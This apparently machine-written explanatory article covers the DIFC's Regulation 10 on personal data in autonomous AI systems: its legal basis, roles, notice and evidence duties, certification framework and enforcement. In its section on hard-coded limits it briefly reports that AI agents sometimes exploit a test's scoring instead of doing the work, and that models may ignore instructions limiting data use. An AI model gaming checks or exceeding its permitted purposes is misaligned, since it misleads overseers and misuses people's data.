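# DIFC Regulation 10: Dubai's Binding Rules on Personal Data in AI Systems

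## How a Dubai free zone came to write its own AI rule, 2004 to 2023

Regulation 10 is a rule on artificial intelligence (AI) and personal data in the Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC), a financial district of Dubai with its own civil and commercial laws, regulators and courts. It is part of the DIFC's Data Protection Regulations and took effect on 1 September 2023. It places legal duties on those who run, or benefit from, systems that process personal data with some degree of autonomy. A breach can lead to a fine, whereas AI policy elsewhere in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the federation to which Dubai belongs, rests largely on charters and principles that carry no legal penalty. The DIFC's power to write such a rule dates back to a change in the UAE's constitution about twenty years earlier.

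### A separate jurisdiction for civil and commercial matters

The UAE constitution divides powers between the federation and its member emirates. The DIFC Courts explain that an amendment to Article 121 allowed the federation to pass a law on financial free zones. The UAE Government's *Federal Law No. (8) of 2004 on Financial Free Zones* (2004) followed on 14 March 2004. A federal decree creates each zone, and the federal Cabinet fixes its location and area. Under Article 3, the zones are subject to all federal law except "the Federal civil and commercial laws", such as those on contracts and companies. Article 7 allows the emirate concerned to issue the regulations its zone needs to operate, so Dubai can replace the excluded federal rules with its own. Under the DIFC's own statute on the application of civil and commercial laws (2004), DIFC law therefore applies in the centre regardless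 of federal law on those matters.

The arrangement served international firms. When the federal law appeared, the DIFC's chief executive, Naser Nabulsi, called it "great news" for financial businesses that had applied for licences or planned to, according to Al Bawaba's *DIFC welcomes federal Financial Free Zone Law*. The law as passed also barred firms in the zones from taking deposits from the national market or dealing in the UAE's currency, the dirham, which kept the zones somewhat separate from the domestic economy.

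Federal criminal law still applies in the zones, so someone who commits fraud in a DIFC office faces the same criminal law as someone who does so outside the zone. Article 3 names only one criminal statute, the federal law on money laundering, but it exempts the zones only from civil and commercial law, so the rest of the criminal law stays in force. The Dubai Financial Services Authority, which regulates financial firms in the centre, interprets the article the same way in its *Laws and Rules*. Federal authorities also keep the right to inspect the zones.

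Article 2 of the UAE Government's *Federal Decree by Law Concerning the Protection of Personal Data* (2021), Decree-Law No. 45 of 2021, exempts companies located in free zones that have "special legislations regarding Personal Data protection". This makes it unnecessary to argue about whether data protection is a civil or commercial subject. *UAE enacts new data protection law*, by the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys, gives the DIFC and Abu Dhabi Global Market, the financial free zone in the neighbouring emirate, as examples of such zones. The DIFC's current data protection law, which replaced an earlier one, came more than a year before the federal decree.

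A free zone is excluded from the decree only if it has its own data protection law. The exclusion also depends on the company rather than the person whose data it holds, so a company in mainland UAE, the territory outside the financial free zones, is not excluded just because that person works in the DIFC.

### Laws, regulations and soft law

"Soft law" usually means charters, principles and guidelines that state what an authority expects but, unlike binding rules, cannot be legally enforced. A company that ignores them may lose goodwill or a government contract, but no regulator can fine it for that alone.

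The DIFC also distinguishes between binding and non-binding instruments. Regulation 10 is made under the DIFC's *Data Protection Law*, DIFC Law No. 5 of 2020 (the 2020 Law), whose first schedule sets out the ranks. The Ruler of Dubai makes DIFC laws. The board of directors of the DIFC Authority, the centre's governing body, makes regulations under those laws, and these are "binding in nature". Guidance is "indicative and non-binding". Under Article 61, anyone who does what a regulation prohibits, or fails to do what it requires, contravenes the 2020 Law itself.

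Regulation 10 thus ranks below a statute but is just as binding. Because it is a regulation, the board can amend it without asking the Ruler for new legislation. However, the board may make regulations only on matters related to the application of the 2020 Law or in furtherance of its purposes, and that law is about personal data, so an AI rule made this way has to be a data protection rule. It can cover a system that assesses job applicants, because such a system handles information about people, but it does not obviously apply to one that only controls the air conditioning.

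The official version of Regulation 10 prints guidance on the same page as the binding text, which can mislead readers. Footnotes headed "Guidance" explain what the drafters meant, often more clearly than the regulation does. They help readers interpret the rule but create no duties. However, Article 53 allows the board to incorporate a standard or code of practice into the regulations by reference, and those subject to it must then comply as if it were part of the regulations.

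### The concepts of the 2020 Law

The 2020 Law came into force on 1 July 2020, replacing a 2007 law. One of its stated purposes is to protect individuals' rights as they apply to personal data "in emerging technologies", so its aims covered new technology before anyone drafted a rule on AI.

Personal data means any information referring to a living person, called the data subject, who is identified or identifiable, directly or indirectly, from a name, a number, location data or some other trait. Processing covers almost anything done with the data, including collecting, storing, combining and erasing it. A controller decides, alone or with others, why and how to process the data. A processor handles the data on a controller's behalf. If a bank in the DIFC hires a payroll company, the bank is the controller of its employees' salary data and the payroll company is the processor. Most of the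 obligations fall on the controller. For example, it must have specific and legitimate purposes, determined when it collects the data.

All of this assumes that a person has decided what the data is for. That is a safe assumption for a payroll company but less so for software that can find new uses for data by itself, and the drafters of Regulation 10 had to address this problem.

The 2020 Law imposes further duties on what it calls High Risk Processing Activities. Processing qualifies if it meets any one of four criteria. The first, which matters most for Regulation 10, covers processing that involves "the adoption of new or different technologies or methods" and either creates "a materially increased risk to the security or rights of a Data Subject" or makes it "more difficult for a Data Subject to exercise his rights". The other three cover large amounts of data where a high risk is likely,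 extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and material amounts of sensitive data such as health records or religious beliefs.

A new technology meets the first limb of the definition only if it also raises the risk or obstructs someone's rights. For instance, data subjects can ask for their data to be erased, and a model that has learned from that data may make erasure hard even if it never leaks anything. The law firm Latham & Watkins compared the statute with European law in *New Data Protection Law in the DIFC* (2020) and found the definition largely consistent with the European Data Protection Board's guidelines on when an organisation should assess the impact of its processing.

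The first extra duty is a data protection impact assessment, which a controller must carry out before it begins High Risk Processing Activities. The assessment must state in writing what processing is planned and why, whether it is necessary and proportionate, its legal basis, the risks it poses to data subjects and how the controller plans to reduce them. If the risks remain particularly high despite these measures, the controller must consult the regulator, which can order the processing to stop.

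The second is to appoint a data protection officer, which controllers and processors must do if they perform High Risk Processing Activities systematically or regularly. Most DIFC public bodies must have one regardless. The officer monitors compliance from inside the organisation, but must be able to act independently and have direct access to senior management. If a controller is required to have an officer, the officer must also assess the controller's processing at least once a year and send the result to the regulator. Regulation 10's Autonomous Systems Officer is based on this role.

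The regulator is the Commissioner of Data Protection. The President of the DIFC appoints the Commissioner, after consulting the board, for renewable terms of up to five years, and may remove the Commissioner only for inability, incapacity or misbehaviour. The office can enter premises to audit a company, investigate complaints, issue directions, impose fines and bring cases before the DIFC Courts. It also drafts the regulations it enforces and submits them to the board for approval. Article 46 requires the Commissioner to act independently and accept no instructions. That independence has limits, because the President also approves the Commissioner's annual budget.

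### From draft to regulation

New regulations normally require a public consultation. The Commissioner publishes the draft with a summary and a statement of its purpose, and the DIFC Authority invites comments for at least thirty days unless the board sets another period. The consultation on what became Regulation 10 ran for 30 days, from 18 April to 17 May 2023, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *DIFC proposed amendments on data protection regulations* (2023).

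The DIFC's consultation paper, *Amended Data Protection Regulations* (2023), covered AI, digital marketing and personal data that former tenants leave behind in their offices, so it listed landlords among its intended readers. The Authority first argued that AI systems use far more personal data than any earlier technology. It added that generative systems, which produce text, images or code, could do much good but could also be "potentially extremely dangerous" through unwanted bias, political or financial consequences, or harm to the data subject. It considered the systems themselves still "a vastly unknown quantity", but thought it could already control how people process data with them.

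This is a sensible but limited argument for starting with data protection. It gives a reason to apply duties that controllers and processors already understand before there is a settled theory of AI risk, but it does not show that those duties are sufficient, and the Authority did not claim that they were. The Authority contrasted its proposal with attempts elsewhere to regulate algorithms directly, called it "a small but important first step", and expected guidance and case studies to prepare the ground for further regulation. Six of the paper's fourteen questions concerned Regulation 10, including one on whether data protection principles were a reasonable starting point at all and another on whether governments should agree on common principles internationally, and through what body.

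That spring, the European Union was debating a draft AI Act that graded systems by risk, while the United Kingdom proposed general principles for its existing regulators to apply. In Pinsent Masons' *DIFC data protection regulations set for AI update*, the lawyer Ross McAlister found the DIFC's principles close to the British ones. The DIFC, however, planned to write its principles into a binding regulation.

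The draft text, the DIFC's *Data Protection Regulations* annexed to the consultation paper, was titled "Personal Data Processed Through Digital Enablement Technology Systems". It described these systems mainly by example, "such as artificial intelligence", and extended the existing terms "controller" and "processor" to the people responsible for them rather than creating new ones. Anyone who used or benefited from a system's output would count as a controller, whether or not they determined the purposes of the processing. Anyone who operated the system for another's benefit, without benefiting from the output, would count as a processor.

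The final version, the DIFC's *Data Protection Regulations* (2023), kept the draft's idea but changed its terms. The title now referred to autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, and Pinsent Masons' *DIFC sets out AI requirements in updated data protection regulations* notes that the definitions of "System", "Deployer", "Operator" and "Provider" were new. According to the guidance notes, when a system helps to set its own purposes, there may be nobody who is, strictly speaking, "in control" of the processing, so responsibility goes to the person who authorises the system or benefits from it. The drafters adapted their definitions from guidelines of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the draft EU Act and draft Chinese measures on generative AI. They also separated the purposes that humans define from those that a system generates itself, and added the Autonomous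 Systems Officer and special conditions for high-risk commercial use, neither of which was in the April draft. These were substantial changes for five months' work, and people who commented in the spring had not seen the most demanding parts of the final rule.

The amended regulations came into force on 1 September 2023. The DIFC's Director of Data Protection announced Regulation 10 on LinkedIn the same day, according to DataGuidance's *DIFC announces amendments to Data Protection Regulations 2020 enter into force* (2023), and the formal press release followed on 7 September. In the release, reproduced in full in Mondo Visione's *DIFC Enacts Amended Data Protection Regulations* (2023), the DIFC gave a reason that had been less prominent in April. It wanted the centre to be a place where the many AI guidelines and principles of governments and other organisations could work together, and developers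 could choose those that fitted best. This would appeal to a district full of international firms, whose head offices may follow different principles.

The release quoted Jacques Visser, the Commissioner, on the merits of an "outcomes-based approach". The April consultation paper had named him as the DIFC Authority's chief legal officer and the contact for public comments. In a small jurisdiction, the body that makes the rules and the office that enforces them may be closely linked.

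The DIFC also said it was the first in the Middle East, Africa and South Asia to enact regulations on the processing of personal data through autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. The law firm Clyde & Co's *DIFC enacts landmark regulation for autonomous and semi-autonomous systems* (2023) more cautiously described the rule as among the first legislative provisions to mention AI in the UAE. Whether the DIFC was first depends on how the claim is worded, because the federal decree of 2021 already covered automated processing, which it defined to include systems that run without any human intervention. The decree also required a data protection officer where new technologies created a high risk to personal data. The DIFC could more safely say that it had written a separate set of duties for such systems. Guidance on those duties was still to come, and the Commissioner's office was considering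 a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which developers, users and regulators would test the rule on actual uses of AI.

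## What Regulation 10 requires of those who use AI systems

Regulation 10 takes up five pages of the DIFC's consolidated regulations, including twelve guidance notes. It defines its terms, sets out what Deployers and Operators must disclose and be able to prove, and then sets conditions that a System must meet before anyone uses it commercially. Suppose a wealth management firm in the DIFC with thirty employees uses an outside vendor's AI assistant to sign up new clients. The assistant runs on the vendor's servers. It chats with applicants, reads their passports and bank statements, drafts a profile of how much investment risk each one can bear, and passes the file to an employee for a decision.

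### Systems and the people behind them

A System is a machine-based system that operates with full or partial autonomy, can process personal data and can generate output from it. Either people or the system itself may define the purposes of the processing. The onboarding assistant qualifies because nobody scripts its whole conversation with an applicant.

Note 2 excludes purely deterministic automation, which is software that has "no degree of autonomy" and does only what people have programmed it to do. A script that rejects every application without a passport number is therefore outside Regulation 10. The drafters excluded such software because the 2020 Law already covers automated processing. Article 38 of that law lets people object to a decision made solely by a machine if it has legal or other serious consequences, and demand a manual review. A credit score from a statistical model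 trained on past loans is harder to classify. The model may always give the same applicant the same score, but no human chose how much weight each fact carries, so it is not clear that humans control the result in the sense the drafters meant.

A Deployer is anyone under whose authority, at whose direction or for whose benefit a System runs, or who benefits from its output. A Deployer need not host the System or choose any of its purposes. A Provider develops a System, or has one developed, to make it available to others. An Operator is a Provider that runs or supervises a System at a Deployer's direction and for the Deployer's benefit.

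In the example, the wealth manager is the Deployer and the vendor is both Provider and Operator. *A Guide to AI Regulation in the DIFC*, by the compliance consultancy Waystone, assigns the roles the same way and treats a firm that builds a system for its own use as a Deployer. The vendor is an Operator only because it runs the assistant. If it sold the software and the wealth manager ran it, the vendor would be only a Provider, and the duties of notice and evidence would fall on the wealth manager alone. A contractor that runs a System somebody else developed and supplied is not an Operator either, because only a Provider can be one. It would normally still be a processor under the 2020 Law.

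Regulation 10.3.4 treats the Deployer as a controller and the Operator as a processor. This is a change for the Deployer, which may have decided neither the purposes nor the means of the processing. Note 12 justifies it by comparing the System to an employee. A company trains its employees to follow its privacy policy and is responsible for what they do with client files, even though it did not choose each act. The drafters argue that a Deployer should likewise keep its System within limits that people have set and be responsible when the System exceeds them.

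The comparison works well for liability but less well for control. An employer can retrain or dismiss a clerk, but a thirty-person wealth management firm cannot retrain its vendor's model. The remedy in note 9 is for Deployers and Operators to buy only from developers that give them contractual assurances. A small firm may not have the bargaining power to get these from a large AI company.

The definition of a Deployer is also very wide. It sets no minimum amount of benefit, and a client who gets an account faster benefits from the assistant's operation. The 2020 Law's exemption for purely personal activity covers a private individual who opens an account this way, but not a DIFC company. The vendor may be a Deployer too if it uses applicants' files to improve its own product. In any case, under Article 24 of the 2020 Law, a processor becomes a controller if it unlawfully starts deciding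 the purposes and means of processing for itself.

Note 1 extends the rule to systems that resemble real people, on the reasoning that a System consists of data, such as its program code. If it looks or behaves like an identifiable living person, that data is about the person, and running the System amounts to processing their personal data. If the assistant's voice sounds like a well-known newsreader's, then on the drafters' view the newsreader becomes a data subject, even if nobody intended the likeness and the assistant handles no other personal data. This is harder to accept for an accidental likeness than for a deliberate imitation, because the 2020 Law defines personal data as information "referring to" a person, and a voice that happens to sound like someone's does not clearly refer to them. The notes are not binding, so a court would have to reach the drafters' result from that definition.

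### Training, notice and evidence

If the wealth manager or the vendor uses clients' bank statements to train the assistant, Regulation 10.2.1 requires those involved to follow the general principles in Article 9 of the DIFC's 2020 Law. For example, they need a lawful basis and a specific purpose, and may use only the data that this purpose requires. Under Article 22, a firm that would otherwise have to delete personal data may keep it in a dataset that it lawfully uses to train an AI system, if this poses no risk to people's rights and the firm has first carried out an impact assessment.

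The duty of notice applies to applications and website services that use Systems to process personal data. When someone first uses the assistant, the notice must alert them to any technology that may process their data without a human starting, controlling or directing it. They must learn whether the assistant keeps to purposes that people have defined or can define more, and how its use affects their legal rights. The notice must also contain a "comprehensive, true and plain description" of five things:

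1. The human-defined purposes, here checking identity and drafting a risk profile.
2. All the human-defined principles and limits within which the System can define further purposes. If the assistant cannot do this, the wealth manager can simply state that.
3. The output and how the firm uses it, here a profile that a member of staff reads before deciding.
4. The principles behind the System's development and design, including built-in safeguards, such as a block on sending documents outside the two firms.
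5. The codes, certifications or principles that the developers followed. The text suggests those of the OECD, the United Nations cultural agency UNESCO, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and Dubai's digital authority, as well as guidelines from UAE financial regulators.

A misleading notice can itself be grounds for an investigation, because Regulation 6.2 allows the Commissioner to investigate complaints about unfair or deceptive practices. These practices also include false public claims to hold a certification or follow a code.

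A truthful notice, however, can limit what a client may later demand. Article 29 of the 2020 Law requires controllers to warn people if they intend to process data in a way that will restrict the rights to correct it, erase it or object to its use, and to satisfy themselves that people understand. Under Article 33, the wealth manager may refuse some erasure requests that it cannot technically meet if it collected the data from the client and clearly warned that erasure would not be feasible. It may not refuse if it processed the data unlawfully or if the client has withdrawn the consent on which the processing depended.

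In its *GPA Global Privacy and Data Protection Awards 2024 Entry Form* (2024), an application to an international association of data protection authorities, the DIFC wrote that Regulation 10 "activates" the Article 29 warning, which had seen little use until then. The drafters said in note 6 that they wanted to let people judge the risks and decide whether to object. But someone who reads the warning while opening an account may have no real choice except to go to another firm.

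The clause also requires notice only to "users". That suits the example, where applicants use the assistant themselves. If staff uploaded the files instead, the applicants would not be users, although note 6 shows that the drafters wanted to reach everyone the processing might affect. The general information duties in Articles 29 and 30 fill part of this gap by requiring a controller to tell people about automated decision-making and the logic behind it.

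The remaining duties arise when somebody asks.

| Clause | Who may ask | What they may ask for | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.2.2(c) | Any affected party | Evidence that the System meets any audit or certification requirements | The assistant's certificate, once requirements exist |
| 10.2.2(d) | Any affected party | Evidence of an algorithm that makes the System seek human intervention when processing may be unfair or discriminatory, and an assessment of the risk of unjust bias or high-risk processing | Proof that staff take over when a risk profile seems to depend on nationality |
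| 10.2.2(e) | Any relevant party | Evidence of a similar algorithm for when authorities must have access to data in a criminal matter, with an assessment | Proof that a police request goes to the firm's lawyers |
| 10.2.2(f) | Any relevant party | Evidence of a similar algorithm for when processing may break Regulation 9, on digital marketing, with an assessment | Proof that the assistant stops before emailing fund offers to a client who has opted out |
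| 10.2.2(g) | Any relevant party | A register of uses | The entries described below |

A rejected applicant is surely an "affected party", but the text does not define the term or explain how a "relevant party" differs. A journalist or a competitor might claim to be a relevant party. The text also does not explicitly require a System to contain these algorithms, although a firm can hardly produce evidence of an algorithm its System lacks.

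The register must record what the firm uses the assistant for, why this use is necessary and proportionate, how clients can access their data, and whether the assistant alone makes decisions. It must also list the outside parties with whom the firm shares data and, where the law permits, the authorities, along with the legal basis for sharing, the contracts with processors, the location of any recipients abroad, and the safeguards for sending data to them. The register may be the most noticeable change for a small firm. The regulations exempt businesses with fewer than fifty employees from keeping ordinary records of processing unless they carry out high-risk processing, but the AI register has no such exemption. Our thirty-person wealth manager might have to keep a register for the assistant but not for its other client files.

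Under Regulation 10.2.2(h), the Commissioner may request any other information needed to show compliance. The same clause allows a Deployer or Operator to redact or summarise evidence, but only as far as necessary to protect its intellectual property or to obey other laws. The firm first decides what to remove, but the Commissioner can then demand the full version and order changes to the redactions, so a vendor cannot use trade secrecy to keep its methods from the regulator. The permission to redact covers the evidence about certification and the three kinds of algorithm, but not the register, so a firm that wanted to hide a supplier's name would need another legal ground.

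### Conditions for commercial use

Regulation 10.3.1 applies five design concepts to any System that may affect a data subject, whether the effect is good or bad. The System's decisions should be ethical, which the text explains mainly as free of bias. It should treat people fairly regardless of race, gender or similar factors. Its processing must be transparent, so that the firm can explain it in non-technical terms with supporting evidence. It must be secure, and there must be ways to hold someone accountable, such as internal monitoring or regular outside audits. Transparency is probably the most demanding requirement for the wealth manager. If the assistant rates a client as cautious, the firm must be able to explain why the model gave a low score, and it may need the vendor's help to do so.

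Under the ethics clause, algorithmic decisions should be "unbiased and mitigated", though the drafters presumably meant that firms should mitigate the bias. The fairness clause is more realistic because it accepts mitigation where a firm cannot avoid bias altogether.

Regulation 10.3.2 prohibits anyone from using, operating, providing or offering a System for commercial use, or benefiting from one, unless the System is designed in line with the five concepts and meets any audit and certification requirements. This applies even to providers that never run a System. The System must also be capable of processing personal data only for purposes that people have defined or approved, or that it defines itself strictly within human-defined principles and limits.

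Suppose the assistant is told to help staff serve clients better, and it begins to sort clients by how likely they are to divorce, because divorces lead to large withdrawals. Nobody chose that purpose, so Regulation 10.3.2 allows it only if a person approves it or it falls within limits that people set beforehand. Article 9 of the 2020 Law also requires specific purposes "determined at the time of collection" and prohibits incompatible uses later. Because the statute ranks above the regulation, a purpose the system defines itself must also be compatible with what the firm told its clients at the start, and predicting their divorces probably would not be.

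High-risk use is subject to four further conditions in Regulation 10.3.3, and a firm must satisfy all of them:

- The Commissioner has established audit and certification requirements for Systems used in high-risk processing.
- The System complies with all of those requirements.
- The System processes personal data solely for purposes that people have defined or approved.
- The Deployer or Operator has appointed an Autonomous Systems Officer.

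Regulation 10 sets four conditions for using a System for high-risk processing and joins them with "and", so a firm must meet all four. In note 11, the drafters confirm that nobody may use a System for this purpose until the Commissioner has issued the requirements it must comply with. None existed on 1 September 2023, so the clause began as a ban, which the later certification framework was meant to lift. Mayer Brown's *AI Regulation in the DIFC* (2026) leaves out the condition that the System comply with the requirements and joins the other three with "or", which would allow a firm to appoint an officer and go ahead without certification.

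The clause covers only the first part of the statutory definition, which concerns new technologies that threaten people's security or rights. The assistant would fall under it if, for example, applicants could no longer have their data erased. The wealth manager would then need to have the assistant certified and appoint an Autonomous Systems Officer. The assistant could no longer define new purposes within preset limits, and a person would have to approve each one. Separately, the firm would have to carry out an impact assessment under the 2020 Law.

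The clause covers only new technologies, and extensive automated evaluation that decides who gets a loan falls under a different part of the definition. Oddly, an established scoring system could therefore be exempt from the four conditions, while an experimental system with less effect on people's lives would have to meet them. Note 11 refers to high-risk processing in general, but the binding text prevails.

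Finally, Regulation 10.3.5 allows data subjects to complain about the outcome of a System's processing. A client who thinks the assistant has underestimated their tolerance for risk can complain to the Commissioner, who may investigate or mediate. The regulation cites Parts 9 and 10 of the 2020 Law for this. Part 9 contains the complaints procedure, but Part 10 contains only exemptions, so citing it looks like a mistake. Under Part 9, the Commissioner can issue an order only after finding a contravention, so the client may get little more than mediation if the assistant reached a poor result while everyone followed the rules.

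If the wealth manager let the assistant reject applicants without a human decision, Article 38 would give those applicants a stronger remedy, a manual review. Since 15 July 2025, people who suffer damage from a breach of the 2020 Law or its regulations have also had a private right to compensation, according to the law firm Kennedys' *The Dubai International Financial Centre amends the Data Protection Law*.

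### "A Deployer or an Operator"

Regulation 10 places the duties of notice and evidence on "a Deployer or an Operator", without settling whether both must act or one is enough. The second reading seems more sensible for notice, since two notices about the same assistant would confuse applicants. It works less well for evidence, because the applicant knows the wealth manager but the vendor holds the algorithms, and each could refer the applicant to the other.

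The rest of the law reduces this problem. As a controller, the wealth manager must in any case inform people about its processing and be able to demonstrate compliance. The 2020 Law also requires a written contract between controller and processor that commits the vendor to helping with data subjects' requests. If several controllers or processors are responsible for the same damage, each is liable for all of it. A careful wealth manager would assume that every duty is its own and use the contract to make the vendor supply the notice text, the evidence and prompt answers. Applicants cannot see that contract, so a clear statement of who must reply would have helped them more. The amendments proposed in June 2026 would leave the division of responsibility as it is, according to Hadef & Partners' *AI and Data Privacy Proposed Changes to the DIFC Data Protection Regulations*.

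### Hard-coded limits and learned models

In the guidance notes, human-defined purposes are "hard coded" into a System, which cannot change them. Any purposes the System generates itself must follow an exhaustive set of hard-coded principles. This describes a conventional program, whose rules an engineer writes line by line. But an assistant like the wealth manager's would probably use a large language model, whose behaviour comes from many numerical values adjusted during training. No line of code in the model lists its permitted purposes. The vendor can instruct it to use passports only for identity checks, but it may not always comply.

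The phrase appears only in notes 7 and 10, which are not binding. The plain-text copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, *DIFC Data Protection Regulations, Regulation 10* (2023), omits the notes. But the binding text still requires a System to be "capable" of processing data only for permitted purposes. On a literal reading, a good record is not enough, because an assistant that used a passport for something else once in ten thousand conversations was capable of doing so all along.

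Training alone is unlikely to bring current models up to that standard. AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little supervision, sometimes exploit a test's scoring instead of doing the work as intended. That is different from misusing a client's data, but it suggests firms should not rely only on a model to follow its instructions.

A better approach is to put the limits in conventional software around the model. The vendor can block the assistant from accessing the marketing database or sending email, and require staff to approve any new kind of task. These restrictions are hard coded, but they cannot fully control what the assistant uses the data it can access for. An assistant that must read bank statements to draft a risk profile could also draw conclusions from them about a client's health or religion.

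The DIFC defends Regulation 10 as outcomes-based and concerned with practical ways to prevent harm. In its award application, it also described a "plug and play" environment in which developers can build on any reasonable set of principles, subject to consultation if the Commissioner asks for it. The September 2023 press release carried by Mondo Visione used the same phrase. So a vendor could design its assistant around the OECD's principles, UNESCO's or the NIST framework and name its choice in the notice.

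This would help a firm show that it had designed the assistant with care. It does not answer the objection about capability, because choosing a framework does not make a model incapable of breaking it. An outcomes-based regulator might accept strong outside controls, regular testing and a low failure rate. That would be reasonable, but the Commissioner would have to read "capable" more loosely than its literal meaning. The literal reading could bar most assistants built on language models from commercial use in the DIFC, which is hard to reconcile with the DIFC's promotion of the rule as supporting innovation.

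## How the rule gained certification, penalties and an enforcement date, 2024 to early 2026

For its first year, Regulation 10 banned the commercial use of Systems for the high-risk processing it covers, because the Commissioner had not yet issued the certification requirements for such use. It makes no exception for Systems already in use, so, read literally, it required a bank relying on a high-risk System on 31 August 2023 to switch it off the next day. There is no sign that the Commissioner enforced the ban.

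### How a System gets a certificate

In September 2024 the Commissioner published an Accreditation and Certification Framework for Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems, according to Waystone's *Regulatory Update Middle East, September 2024* (2024). Under the framework, the Commissioner accredits organisations as certification bodies, which then certify Systems.

An organisation applies to the Commissioner for approval, and the Commissioner assesses it against a list of criteria. The criteria include independence, expertise in the subject of the certification, and transparent procedures for handling complaints and disputes, according to GCC LexAI's *DIFC Regulation 10*, a machine-written summary in a database of Gulf AI rules.

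The second part concerns the System. Anyone who uses, operates, provides or offers a System for commercial high-risk processing may need a certificate, whether they are a Deployer, an Operator or a Provider. The certification body checks the System against the framework's audit criteria, and the people behind it must also follow the principles in a set of programme requirements. Waystone adds that firms need an internal governance framework for their AI, along with other technical and organisational measures.

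Each certificate covers one System, not the whole company, as the compliance software firm Vanta points out. A bank with three high-risk Systems would need three certificates.

Suppose the wealth manager's onboarding assistant was trained on clients' files and their data cannot be removed from it, so that its use counts as high-risk. The vendor could sensibly apply for certification, since it holds the design documents and could show the certificate to all its customers. But Regulation 10 also limits the purposes for which each Deployer's System can process data, and an audit of the assistant under one customer's settings is weak evidence about the assistant under another's. The audit would also soon be out of date if the vendor replaced the underlying language model every few months.

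The framework binds firms, unlike the Commissioner's ordinary guidance, because Regulation 10.3.3 makes compliance with the framework's requirements a condition of high-risk use. A firm that ignores those requirements breaches the regulation, even though the DIFC Authority's board never enacted the framework.

### One known certification body

By November 2025, firms had at least one approved certifier to use. Pinsent Masons' *A closer look at Regulation 10 (including certification requirements)* (2025), a webinar announcement, describes the privacy consultancy White Label Consultancy as "currently the only external" body approved to certify. The word "external" leaves open whether an office within the DIFC can also certify.

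White Label Consultancy and the law firm jointly presented the webinar, which included tips on managing the certification process. General teaching like this is harmless, but a consultancy that helped a client build its compliance programme and then certified it would be judging its own work. The framework's independence criterion ought to rule that out. With so few certifiers, though, firms may find it hard to use different companies for advice and certification.

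Neither the DIFC nor White Label Consultancy appears to have announced a certified System. Some certificates may be unpublicised, although a vendor would have good reason to advertise one. If there are none, the 2023 ban still applies in practice. High-risk use is allowed only if the Commissioner has set requirements and the firm complies with them. The Commissioner has set them, but a firm can hardly show that it complies without a certificate. A high-risk user can then stop, redesign the System so that it no longer increases the risk to people's data or rights, or continue in breach while it waits for an audit.

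Waystone and Baker McKenzie's *United Arab Emirates* both say the DIFC published the certification framework in 2024. In a January 2026 article republished by Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' writing, Mayer Brown still expected further guidance on certification during the year. This could suggest that the requirements did not yet exist, but the remark makes sense only if it refers to additional detail. The DIFC returned to the subject in June 2026, when it proposed a new Regulation 11 on accreditation and certification.

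Baker McKenzie's article is mainly about the Dubai AI Seal, which the Dubai government uses to identify reliable AI suppliers for procurement. Having the seal does not make a company compliant with Regulation 10, but its customers could easily assume it does, since both are Dubai schemes for trustworthy AI.

### The committee, the Accelerator and the officer's job

The Commissioner had outside help with the framework. The DIFC's award application, published online as Global Privacy Assembly's *B3. Dubai International Financial Centre* (2024), describes an advisory committee of experts that included other members of the assembly, two privacy think tanks (the Centre for Information Policy Leadership and the Future of Privacy Forum) and the International Association of Privacy Professionals. The committee was to work on a governance framework and on accreditation and certification, and to help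 write the "job description" of the Autonomous Systems Officer (ASO), called the "Automated Systems Officer" in the application. The DIFC also expected the committee to hold the Commissioner to a high standard in administering the rule, although advisers can only criticise a regulator, not overrule it.

The supervised trial that the Commissioner's office was considering in 2023 became the Regulation 10 Accelerator. Waystone reports a "soft launch" and describes the Accelerator as a sandbox where firms can test a System against Regulation 10 and privacy by design, the principle that developers should build in data protection from the start. The testing covers legal, technical, privacy and policy questions. Firms that are developing, buying or already using a System can apply, and GCC LexAI says companies outside the DIFC can too. Applicants supply a design document and something to demonstrate,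 such as a test version of the System, and sign a mutual non-disclosure agreement if asked.

For the wealth manager, the Accelerator could be a cheap way to find out whether its assistant counts as high-risk before paying for an audit. The Accelerator does not replace the audit, because Regulation 10 has no exception for Systems under test. A firm already using a high-risk System also takes some risk by applying, because it may reveal a breach to the regulator. The non-disclosure agreement protects the firm's trade secrets from outsiders, but it is less clear that it would stop the Commissioner from acting on the test results.

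The DIFC also ran a public survey on what people expected of the ASO. Waystone advised firms to consider whether an existing employee could do the job, and to expect guidance on it later. Firms could appoint someone before the results came out, because Regulation 10 already models the role on the data protection officer's. But data protection officers usually have a legal or compliance background, which alone probably doesn't equip them to supervise a language model.

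### Whom the rule binds

Regulation 10 applies to those the 2020 Law covers. Article 6 of that law covers any controller or processor incorporated in the DIFC, wherever it processes the data. It also covers any incorporated elsewhere that process data in the DIFC under stable arrangements and more than occasionally. According to the DIFC's *Frequently Asked Questions*, processing takes place "in the DIFC" when the equipment or staff used for it are physically there.

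The rule plainly binds the wealth manager. Its application to the vendor is less clear if the vendor is an Irish company whose servers and engineers are all in Dublin, because under the physical test it processes nothing in the DIFC. Yet the FAQs also state that the law applies to an outside company's processing under an ongoing contract with a DIFC firm, and that such a company may face fines and claims. These two statements are hard to reconcile, and the FAQs carry a disclaimer that they do not have the force of law. Amendments to the 2020 Law in force since 15 July 2025 extended its reach over organisations outside the centre, so a foreign vendor now has a weaker argument that the rule does not apply to it. Collecting a fine in Dublin would still be hard. The wealth manager, as controller, is easier to pursue, which gives it another reason to insist on a good contract.

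### Complaints, fines and court claims

A rejected applicant who blames the assistant would normally complain first to the wealth manager and then to the Commissioner. The Commissioner's office decides whether to investigate, mediate or do neither, for instance because the complainant has not yet tried a better way to resolve the problem. It closes most investigations within six months. According to the FAQs, most settlements consist of an apology, the release of some information or something similar. The Commissioner may issue recommendations or a direction, which is an order to do or stop doing something.

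The Commissioner may fine a firm found in contravention. The firm can object, and the Commissioner can ask the DIFC Courts to order payment. Under Article 63, a party that disagrees with a finding or direction has thirty days to appeal to the same courts. A complainant can also appeal a finding of no contravention. The courts can award damages, impose fines and make their own findings of fact.

The size of a fine depends on its legal basis. Schedule 2 of the 2020 Law lists particular failures and the maximum fine for each. One is failing to notify the Commissioner that a firm processes personal data, according to the DIFC's *Notifications* page. The July 2025 amendments introduced fines of $25,000 to $50,000 for certain named failures. Noqta (2026), a technology website, lists fines starting at roughly $25,000 among the highlights of Regulation 10, which could give the impression that this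 is the fine for breaching it.

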